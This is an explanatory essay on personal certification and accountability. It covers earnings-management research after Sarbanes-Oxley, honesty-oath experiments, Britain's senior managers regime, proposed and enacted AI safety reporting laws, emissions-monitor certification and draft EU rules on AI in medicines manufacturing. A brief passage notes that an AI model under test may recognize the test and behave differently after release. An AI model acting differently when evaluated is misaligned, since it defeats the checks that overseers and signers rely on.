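Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, estimated what level of accruals was normal for each industry in each year, given a company's sales growth and its investment in plant and equipment. They treated the remainder as discretionary:

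*Discretionary accruals = (profit − operating cash flow) ÷ last year's total assets − the normal level*

Suppose a company had assets of $500 million last year and now reports $40 million of profit and $25 million of operating cash flow. Its accruals are the difference, $15 million, or 3 percent of assets. If the normal level for such a company is minus 1 percent, its discretionary accruals are 4 percent of assets, and a researcher will suspect that managers have inflated the profit.

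The sample covered 8,157 companies outside finance from 1987 to 2005. Discretionary accruals grew until 2001, especially in 2000 and 2001, and then fell significantly. Most of the fall came from accruals that had increased profits.

Managers can also raise profits by changing how they run the business. A factory that makes more machines than it can sell spreads its fixed costs over more units, so each machine sold appears cheaper to make. A company can offer discounts to bring sales forward, or cut research and advertising. Using unusual cash flows, production costs and spending as signs of this "real" manipulation, Cohen and colleagues found more of it after 2002. Companies that had only just met a profit target showed the same shift, with less manipulation through accruals and more through business decisions. In a survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80 percent of participants said they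 would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target.

A certificate of accurate accounts does not prevent this. A finance chief who postpones maintenance in December to reach her profit target can truthfully certify the result, because the company really did spend less. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* links the increase in real manipulation to lower company value, which investors were slow to recognize.

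The study cannot show that the certificates alone caused the fall in accruals, because the Act also introduced a new regulator for auditors, stricter rules on internal controls and heavier penalties. The study had no comparable group of companies that were not subject to the Act. The scandals had also frightened managers, and prosecutors were publicly pursuing executives. Cohen and colleagues write that the cause of the decline "cannot be inferred from this analysis". Accruals also tend to reverse, since a sale booked early is missing from the next period, so some fall after the peak was likely anyway.

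The measure is also crude. The researchers examined 12 companies with very high discretionary accruals and found large write-offs and restructuring charges at more than half of them, and merger costs or fast growth in unpaid bills and inventory at the others. Some of these may have been manipulation, but many companies have honest reasons for a write-off. The combined measure of real manipulation was already unusually high in 2000 and 2001, which makes it harder to argue that the Act pushed managers into such manipulation.

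Later work has weakened the original finding. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, had mixed success reproducing the original results. They supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended partly on research design choices. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, that real manipulation stayed lower, and that accrual manipulation eventually returned to its old level. If that is right, the early drop in accrual manipulation disappeared while officers were still signing the same certificates every quarter, a pattern that fear of prosecution after Enron would explain better than the signature does.

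Comparing companies that voluntarily sign certificates with those that don't is a poor test of whether signing changes behavior. According to *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014), companies that chose to include a certificate were less likely to manipulate profits upward. But managers with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so the companies that signed may already have been more careful.

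### False certification as a separate charge

Officers might take more care if they expected to be punished for a false certificate even when nobody could prove a wider fraud. No reliable public count exists of how often American authorities charge false certification alone, and the best-known cases do not suggest that it is common. Scrushy, Kushner and the two HealthSouth executives who pleaded guilty in March 2003 all faced other allegations. The SEC's case over QSGI's controls came closer to being about certification alone.

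A low number of separate charges could mean that officers rarely sign false certificates, or that investigators discover a false certificate only after they have found the fraud behind it. Either way, the practical risk to an officer who signs seems to come mostly from involvement in a larger failure.

### Moving the signature to the top

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues published three studies that appeared to show that people are more honest when they sign a form before filling it in. Forms usually ask for a signature at the end. The researchers reasoned that signing first would remind people of their ethics before they had a chance to cheat.

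In the first study, 101 people solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. Among those who signed at the bottom, 79 percent overstated their scores, compared with 37 percent of those who signed at the top. In the third study, a car insurer asked 13,488 customers for their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which looked like honesty because higher mileage can mean a higher premium. Governments around the world began asking people to sign forms at the top.

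*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. The team included all five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper. Moving the signature made no detectable difference in any of the six studies. The last one repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect one-seventh as large as the original. The team also found that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, although the insurer had supposedly assigned customers at random.

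After the team published the old data, the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence in 2021 that somebody had fabricated the insurance figures. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Real people often round their mileage to the nearest hundred or thousand, but the new readings showed no sign of rounding. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and appeared to be copies of the other half with small random numbers added. The journal retracted the paper that year.

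Two years later, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023) showed that someone had tampered with the puzzle study too. A hidden record in the spreadsheet indicated that someone had moved rows by hand from one group to another. Eight suspicious rows all showed a very large effect in the predicted direction.

The 2020 experiments refute the claim that moving a signature from the bottom of a form to the top makes people noticeably more honest. The fabrication removes the main evidence for that claim, but it does not show that signatures are useless. Kristal and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about signing compared with not signing. Their participants also reported their own results and faced no threat of prosecution or of losing a licence. Financial officers, Qualified Persons and aviation engineers sign after the work is done because they are certifying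 a finished report, batch or set of data, and their duty to sign did not depend on the 2012 result.

### Signing compared with not signing

A few experiments compare people who sign a statement or take an oath with people who do neither. In *Collective Honesty?*, people again reported their own puzzle scores for money. Two of the 20 who signed a statement overstated their scores, compared with nine of the 23 who did not sign. The difference is large, but it would not have been statistically significant if two or three more signers had overstated theirs.

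*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which one player sends another a message that may be false. When the experimenters offered players a truth-telling oath to sign, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 percent, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The oath reduced lies that harmed the other player much more than lies that benefited both. It may therefore work less well for company reports, because a manager who hides a bad figure can tell himself that he is protecting his colleagues' jobs as well as his own.

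Larger studies find modest effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* draws on seven preregistered experiments and concludes that written oaths may help, but the effect is small. The wording seems to matter. When 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online tax game for money, 10 of the 21 oaths tested raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor members of the public predicted which oath would work best.

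The players in these games knew the truth and decided whether to tell it. In the machinery group, an oath might have made the subsidiary's president uncomfortable enough to mention his suspicions. It could not have helped the finance chief, who was already honest. Signing could help in her case only by making her check more carefully, and none of these experiments tested whether it does. Boeing's survey of its unit members measured the pressure on signers, so it doesn't show how carefully they checked.

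### Britain's senior managers

In 2016, after the financial crisis, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applies personal accountability across the financial industry. A bank or other financial firm must get a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager, and must keep a statement of that person's responsibilities. Below that level, the firm itself must certify every year that staff who could cause significant harm are "fit and proper" to do their jobs.

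These certificates concern people, not a report or batch, and the rules for senior managers are closer to Thompson's idea of appointing overseers in advance. The regime is therefore useful evidence about personal accountability but only indirect evidence about signing safety reports.

The government consulted on reforms between July and October 2025 and published its response, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, in April 2026. Most respondents wanted to remove the annual certificates from the statute. Firms with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of individual assessments a year, which took up the time of HR, compliance staff and line managers. Several called the certificate a formality that added little to what they already recorded. They also complained about having to update statements of responsibilities for small changes, such as temporary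 cover for an absent manager.

A small minority disagreed, arguing that the certificates support a culture of personal accountability among staff below the most senior level, and that standards could become inconsistent without them, particularly at smaller firms. Respondents also disagreed about how many senior posts the rules should cover. Some warned that a much shorter list would leave risks without a clear owner, or give too much responsibility to the managers still on it.

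The government accepted the majority's view. It plans to remove the certification rules from the statute and let the regulators write lighter ones. It also plans to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The government and the regulators both aim to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". The regulators first made the changes that were within their own powers, and most took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *PS26/6* (2026). The rest need legislation, and the King's Speech of 13 May included a bill to carry out the cut, Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) reported.

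The consultation provides weak evidence about conduct. Many of its 58 responses came from firms and trade associations that would save money if Parliament relaxed the rules. Firms know how many hours they spend on certificates, but nobody can count the customers who avoided harm because a manager was more careful. The Treasury's response does not compare misconduct before and after 2016, or between firms inside and outside the regime. Its conclusion that several requirements bring no additional improvement in conduct is based largely on the experience and opinions of people who work under them.

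The evidence of drawbacks is more direct, though it comes from the same people. Several firms told the Treasury that the accountability rules put off foreign candidates for senior posts, particularly Americans. They did not say how many. The deterred candidates may have been careless, in which case the rules worked as intended, but they might equally have been careful people who didn't want to answer for a large organization they could not fully see into. Firms also blamed slow approvals, delays in criminal records checks and Britain's rules on deferring pay. By April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority was deciding 94.7 percent of applications within two months, so waiting for the regulator was probably a smaller obstacle than some firms suggested.

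Personal liability can also make signers too cautious. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Lobo and Zhou, which found that American companies reported profits more conservatively after officers began to certify them. An officer who understates profits to protect herself gives investors a distorted picture, though they may welcome some caution after a scandal.

A signature is more likely to change what people do when it comes with something specific to check. The British complaints about paperwork concern the yearly certification of advisers. A firm often has little new to examine when it certifies the same adviser again, so the exercise can easily become a formality. A QP or an aviation engineer has new test results or drawings to examine each time.

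## Who has to sign AI safety reports today

In 2024 California nearly required senior executives at the leading AI companies to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. The state laws that followed don't require this of any frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). They penalize companies for false statements, and Illinois will also require an outside auditor's signature.

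### SB 1047's annual certificate

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody was yet known to have built such a model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024).

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in its text of 8 April, required a developer's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to sign an annual certificate of compliance and send it to a new state office. That clause did not mention perjury, but the bill put another certificate under penalty of perjury, in which a developer explained why a planned model would have no hazardous capability. The text of 16 April, the California Legislature's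 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the annual certificate under penalty of perjury too.

The officer had to certify that the company had met the bill's safety requirements. The certificate also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, give the results of the capability tests, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it. Some requirements were easy to check, such as whether the company had given the state a copy of the protocol. Another barred the company from releasing a model while there was still an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use it to cause harm such as mass casualties. Certifying compliance with that rule meant certifying a judgement on which experts disagree.

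In California, perjury means wilfully stating something material that you know to be false, and it carries two to four years in prison. The state's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement of something you do not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. A chief technology officer who certified compliance without qualification, not knowing whether the tests were good enough, could therefore have risked a perjury charge. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a finance chief certifies only that a report is true as far as she knows. The new state office would have set the format of the AI certificate and could have let officers qualify their statements in the same way.

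In June the Assembly committee proposed that, from 2028, a developer would also need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. The auditor could then have held back a model, much as a Qualified Person holds back a batch of medicine. By the end of the summer the proposal had been dropped, and the final bill required yearly audits instead.

Wiener removed the perjury clause from the bill in August. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that he had also dropped plans for a new state office and changed the legal standard for developers. In a July letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the AI company Anthropic had proposed that the bill focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than on enforcement before any harm. Wiener said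 the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill and called the changes "more about optics than substance".

The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the amended bill no longer created any criminal liability, replaced "certifications" with "statements", and let the state seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The company would have faced no civil penalty for a false statement that caused neither, though the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction.

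The bill that the California Legislature passed kept the officer's signature from the April text and added a requirement that the statement describe how the officer had verified compliance. The description had to include the materials she had reviewed, the testing done to support the statement, and how to contact any third parties she had relied on. Sarbanes-Oxley has no equivalent requirement. Under such a rule, Cedric Kushner, the boxing promoter who allegedly certified his company's report without reading it, would have had to leave the description blank or make it up. The final bill had a weaker sanction than the April text but was a better test of whether the officer had made a reasonable inquiry.

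The officer would have signed within 30 days after the model's first release and then once a year, too late to hold back the release. If a model's computing power had cost $200 million, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that caused harm and up to $60 million for a later one. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke their duties would also have faced civil penalties. The bill set no penalty for the officer, so in Duff's terms she would have been answerable for the statement but not clearly liable for it. Any punishment would have depended on existing law.

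The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9, according to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He did not give the officer's signature as a reason.

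### False statements in California and New York

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish reports on their models and a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

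SB 53 does not require anyone to sign these documents. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must describe their internal governance, but they decide who does what. The duty to be truthful falls on the company, which may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

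New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought much of it into line with California's law. Like that law, it penalizes the developer rather than an officer. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Suppose a developer reports that outside testers found no serious hacking ability in its new model. One testing team did find some, but an employee accidentally dropped that result while combining the spreadsheets, and nobody checked the summary against the testers' own reports. The company believed the statement it published, but it was false. Under SB 53, the statement must have been reasonable as well as honestly believed, and publishing it without that check probably was not reasonable. California's rule therefore works much like a negligence standard. It gives the company a reason to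 check, but the maximum penalty for this violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and none of the company's managers has to explain the mistake in person.

California's legislators will have regular occasions to reconsider SB 53, because it directs the state's Department of Technology to assess the law every year and recommend updates, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

### The outside auditor's signature in Illinois

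Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires annual outside audits from 2028, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. SB 1047 had a nearly identical clause. It also would have required an officer's signature, but that requirement did not become law.

Lawmakers may find it easier to ask an auditor than a chief executive to sign. Signing is already part of an auditor's job, and she can refuse without halting her own company's product. But she arrives after the work is done and depends on the developer for access to its records and staff. The developer also pays for the audit, as aircraft makers pay the delegates who sign on the FAA's behalf.

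The Illinois requirement is still stricter in one way than the American rules for financial audits. American accounting firms sign an audit report in the firm's name and separately tell the audit regulator which partner led the work. In Britain, the lead partner has had to sign in their own name since 2008. Illinois follows the British approach, so readers of a badly mistaken audit will know whom to question.

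"Certifying the results" could mean confirming that the report honestly sets out what the auditor's team found, or vouching that the findings are correct. If the developer hid a failed test from the auditor, the certificate would be true only in the first sense.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, a federal bill known as the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require signatures from two outsiders but none from the developer's officers.

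Under the bill, a "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety framework, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial stake in each other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the outcome. Such an audit can't show that the framework is good, because a company that promises little can comply fully. However, the bill would also have a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks.

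Companies in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a firm licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months, and its lead assessment partner, or an equivalent official, would certify four matters:

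1. The report is accurate and omits no material information.
2. The verifier was qualified to do the assessment.
3. The verifier has no conflicts of interest.
4. The assessment complied with the regulations.

The last three concern the verifier itself, and the partner can check them in her own firm's files. The first covers everything the developer showed her, without the words "to my knowledge". It also covers a forecast, the opinion that a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster. The partner can certify the number of tests her team ran as accurate, but it is less clear what that means for an opinion. The bill's wording for such opinions is more careful elsewhere. After the developer responds to a report, the partner signs a second document giving her "professional judgment" on whether the planned corrections are adequate.

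The bill also requires the verifier to send a supplemental report to the developer and the government within seven days if new information undermines an earlier finding that the precautions were adequate. This suits models whose abilities people keep discovering after release. The other AI certificates described here have no such deadline. The verifier may hire specialists for part of the work, but remains responsible for the whole assessment, including the certifications.

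### Immunity for the verifier

If a verified model contributes to a catastrophe, the bill protects the verifier from nearly every lawsuit. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. Under that definition, the verifier must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

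Suppose attackers use a verified model to black out a region, causing $3 billion of damage but no injuries. The businesses that lost money could not sue the verifier, even if its partner had lied in the certificate, because the exception does not cover property. If 60 hospital patients died, their families could sue, but they could not demand the verifier's internal emails until it had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled. Read literally, the immunity covers only harm on the scale of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage), so a verifier might be easier to sue over a smaller disaster.

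Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since a single court judgment could exceed everything they own. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the verifier's licence. Its regulations would have to provide for revoking the licence if verified models turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This comes close to strict liability for the firm, and losing the licence would end its business of verifying the largest developers.

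The partner's own position is less clear. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. It also does not license partners individually, so a partner whose firm had lost its licence could apparently join another, whereas a regulator can suspend a Qualified Person wherever she works. But the immunity clause protects the organization and does not mention its staff, so a victim might try to sue the partner personally.

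### What the developer would promise

Developers would also have to publish a report on each new or substantially changed model. The bill forbids them to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in the report or to convey a false impression. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

California's law has a similar exemption, but the word "knowingly" makes the federal rule much weaker. The developer that lost a test result in a spreadsheet would not violate the FRONTIER Act's rule on false statements, however careless it had been, because nobody knew the report was wrong. The exemption hardly seems necessary, since a company seldom makes a statement in good faith while knowing it is inaccurate. It might protect a deliberate simplification, or an omission made for security reasons that leaves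 readers with a false impression.

If the junior employee had dropped the result on purpose, a court would have to decide whether the company "knew" what that employee knew. American courts disagree about how far they can combine different employees' knowledge. Prosecutors had a similar difficulty with General Motors. If an officer had signed a certificate, the court could examine what that officer knew, but the bill's reporting and verification rules don't require one.

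The bill does make large developers name people for other purposes. They must register with the Commerce Department and list three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving inquiries but does not vouch for anything. The bill's only criminal provision allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates, or directs others to violate, an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. An executive could go to prison for keeping a model running in violation of such an order, but the bill itself would not penalize her for approving a false report that delayed the order.

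The bill would also override state law. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it targets. States could no longer set rules for developers on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The ban on disclosure rules would probably cover a state law requiring a chief executive to certify a risk report, so if the bill passed as written, any such requirement would have to come from Congress.

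The White House's September 2026 joint commitment on AI is a pledge, not a statute, so it creates no legal duty to attest either.

### The European declaration of conformity

The European Union requires a named person's signature for a different kind of product, high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, a company must draw up a declaration of conformity under the EU's AI Act, stating that the system complies with the Act and that the company issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. The declaration must give the signer's name and function and say on whose behalf they signed. The company must keep it available to the authorities for ten years.

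Like the Qualified Person's certificate, the declaration must be signed before the product goes on sale, and its wording is not limited to what the signer knew. But a Qualified Person needs a degree and years of experience, while the AI Act requires no particular rank or training for the signer. A company could give the job to its head of engineering or to a compliance assistant. Companies that break their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act sets no fine for the signer as an individual.

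The EU has postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A frontier model is not in itself a high-risk system, so its developer does not have to sign a declaration for it. General-purpose models have separate rules, detailed mostly in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that adopt the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

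The code divides responsibility for those risks among several people. It expects a board committee or similar body to oversee them and particular executives to be responsible for managing them. At least one executive must support and monitor the work without running the research or products that create the risk. Someone else provides assurance, as an internal auditor would. This is close to Thompson's idea of appointing independent overseers in advance, but the code does not require any of these people to certify that the report is true.

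### Who approves reports inside the companies

Developers' own frameworks mostly describe who makes decisions. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a report on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed such reports and made recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decided whether to release the model and accepted any remaining risk.

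Approving a release is different from certifying a safety report. An executive who approves a release judges that the company should go ahead, which she may believe even if she knows the tests were limited. An executive who certifies the report states that it describes those tests correctly. If the report later proves false, she has to explain why she vouched for it, while an executive who only approved the release can say she made a reasonable decision on the information she had. A company can also rewrite its own approval rules, and an executive who ignores them answers to the board before any regulator.

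Top executives at some developers already sign another kind of legal certificate. Alphabet and Meta are listed in the United States, so their chief executives and finance chiefs must certify every annual and quarterly report under Sarbanes-Oxley. If a failed safety test were important to shareholders, the disclosure controls these officers certify should alert them to it. But the certificate is meant to protect investors, so the officers could truthfully certify a report that omitted a serious danger to the public if it had little effect on the share price.

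Few companies describe a senior post devoted to these risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from other dangerous industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, so at least half the companies scored zero. The assessment graded published documents, so some companies may have such an officer without mentioning it. But if a legislature required chief risk officers to sign, many developers would first have to create the post or give the duty to an executive who also wants the model released.

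## What a signer can check when machines produce the data

The manager who signs a report on forty tests of a pressure valve can ask when somebody last compared the sensor that recorded the burst pressures with a trusted gauge. If an AI model summarized the test logs, she can check the summary against some of them, though she will seldom have time to read all forty. If the product is itself an AI model and the tests are attempts to get its help with a cyberattack, she can check that the tests took place and that the report gives the results correctly. She cannot check as directly that the model will behave the same way after release because, unlike a valve, it may recognize a test and act differently.

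An AI developer's safety report can combine these problems, with one model under test, another grading its answers and a third drafting the text.

### Power-plant monitors

American power plants have certified instrument readings since the 1990s. Under the federal Acid Rain Program, a plant needs an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Monitors in the chimney measure the gas continuously, and nobody at the plant could reproduce a year of hourly readings by hand.

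*§ 72.21 Submissions*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), still requires one person, the designated representative, to sign and certify everything the plant submits under the programme. The owners choose her by a binding agreement. According to the eCFR, she certifies on taking the job that she has all the authority she needs and that her acts and omissions fully bind every owner and operator.

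The eCFR requires her to certify "under penalty of law" that she has personally examined each submission. She must also certify that it is true, accurate and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief, based on her inquiry of the people mainly responsible for obtaining the information. The certificate includes a warning that a false statement can lead to a fine or imprisonment. In a related programme for nitrogen oxides, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acts on a submission only if the representative has certified it, according to FindLaw's *§ 40.97.814 Responsibilities of designated representative and alternate designated representative*.

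The inquiry in this certificate consists of questioning people, who in turn rely on the monitors. Separate rules require the company to put each monitor through certification tests before using it in the programme, according to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, which reproduces the regulations. The company must also notify the EPA and the state authorities of the tests. According to the eCFR, the EPA has 120 days to review a complete application and can disapprove a monitor that performs too poorly.

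After that, the EPA's monitoring rules require the plant to check each monitor daily against gas of a known concentration. Once or twice a year, testers also bring their own equipment to the chimney and measure the same gas by a reference method that the EPA has approved. They make at least nine paired measurements and calculate:

*Relative accuracy = (average difference + margin of error) ÷ average reference reading*

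Suppose the reference method gives an average of 500 parts per million and the monitor gives 485, with a margin of error of 6 on the average difference of 15. The relative accuracy is (15 + 6) ÷ 500, or 4.2 percent, and the monitor passes because the usual limit is 10 percent. But 15 is larger than 6, so the monitor reads low by more than chance would explain. The plant must therefore multiply its later readings by 1 + 15 ÷ 485, or about 1.03, although it could not have adjusted them down if the monitor had read high. A plant that would have reported 10,000 tons must now report about 10,300 and find allowances for the extra 300.

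Monitors also break down, and a plant's operator might want this to happen on the plant's dirtiest days. The EPA's rules remove most of the benefit by prescribing a substitute value for the missing hours, which rises as the monitor's record gets worse. The table shows the values for a 30-hour gap in sulphur dioxide readings at an imaginary plant that normally emits 500 parts per million.

| Share of operating hours with valid readings | What the plant must report for the gap | At this plant |
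|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | The level that only a tenth of the last 720 valid hours exceeded* | 620 |
| 90 to 95 percent | The level that only a twentieth of them exceeded* | 700 |
| 80 to 90 percent | The highest of the last 720 valid hours | 900 |
| Below 80 percent | The highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | 2,000 |

*Or the average of the hours just before and after the gap, if that is higher.

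These rules make it reasonable for the representative to rely on the monitor's data even if she knows no chemistry. She can ask for the date and result of the last reference test, find out whether the plant applied the correction, and look up the share of valid hours. The reference equipment gives her independent evidence about the monitor. A plant with poor data also has to surrender more allowances, so her employer already has a reason to keep the monitor working.

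Everyone at the plant knows when the testers are coming, so staff could tune the equipment the day before. This weakness in the method matters little for monitors, because a monitor works the same way whether or not testers are present.

### Records in a medicines factory

A Qualified Person (QP) also relies on instruments and the computers that store their readings. If a QP reads that a pallet of syringes never rose above 8 °C, she needs to know that the recorder was accurate and that nobody edited the file afterwards.

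The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) covers computerised systems in medicines factories. Companies should validate such a system, using documented tests to show that it does its job, and re-evaluate it periodically. When a computer replaces manual work, the overall risk should not rise. Reviewers should be able to print the records that support a batch's release with a mark showing whether the data have changed since entry. If a company certifies batches on a computer, the system should let only QPs do so. But companies need only consider, depending on risk, whether to build in an audit trail, a log of who changed or deleted what.

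A proposed revision, *Annex 11*, would be much stricter. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, drafted it with the European regulators. The audit trail would have to stay on, and no user could edit it. Whenever someone changed a value, the system would record the old and new values and prompt the user for a reason. A colleague who had not done the work would review the trail, normally before the batch was released, and the QP would have access to any review that directly affected her decision. A company that relied on a software vendor's tests would remain fully responsible and have to be able to explain those tests from its own site.

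An audit trail would reveal the error if a technician had changed a reading from 15 °C to 7 °C, but not if a faulty sensor had recorded 7 °C in the first place. The QP therefore also needs calibration records.

### The draft European rules on AI

A factory might use an AI model to examine photographs of 40,000 filled syringes and reject the cracked ones. The QP would be relying on thousands of judgements that no employee had made. In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* for such cases. It covers machine learning in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, the medicine's quality or data integrity.

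For those uses, the draft permits only models that are static, meaning they stop learning once the company starts using them, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same photograph. The draft rules out generative AI and large language models for critical work. In less important work, a company may use them if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

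Freezing a model and making its answers repeatable both help a signer. Test results from March still apply if the model has not changed since then, and an inspector can reproduce a disputed answer. The answers can still be wrong, because a frozen model can repeat the same mistake 40,000 times.

The draft therefore requires an expert in the manufacturing process to set the pass mark before the test begins, and requires the model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 92 of every 100 cracked syringes, the company has to know that figure before it can approve a model. The test pictures should cover rare defects as well as common ones, with enough of each for the results to be statistically meaningful. The people who train the model should not have seen the test pictures. The company records how often it has used each set of test data, because a developer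 who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same test learns little from the pass.

Testers also record which features of a picture led to each decision, so they can notice a model that rejects syringes because of the lighting. When a model's confidence in an answer is low, it may have to mark the syringe "undecided" for a person to judge.

The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor her training and consistency as it would for a manual job, and keep records. In critical work, she may have to review every output.

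Such a review can fail. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of deviations. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. Months later, someone compared the sites and noticed that one had never had a deviation rated high. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the event low or medium.

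The reviewers looked at one rating at a time, so they could have read every output for another year without noticing the fault. Comparing the totals for each site revealed it and took far less work.

None of these new rules applied yet in late 2026. Bhandari's column of 4 November described Annex 22 as still a consultation draft, which had drawn about 1,300 comments. In February the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had hoped for a final text by the end of the year, but by June its *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected publication date. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the revised Annex 11 had drawn about 2,900 comments, which the drafters still had to review in detail in April. The 2011 version of Annex 11 remains in force, according to the software vendor Scilife.

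The ban on generative AI in critical work may not remain in the final text. Many commenters wanted regulators to judge each use by its risk. At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, described in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts how well "guardrails" could prevent or catch invented data. It also asked what human oversight a company would still need, and whether some critical decisions would remain too dangerous even with both guardrails and oversight. If the final text allows language models, QPs will lose the assurance that the same input always gives the same output, and will need some other reason to rely on the model.

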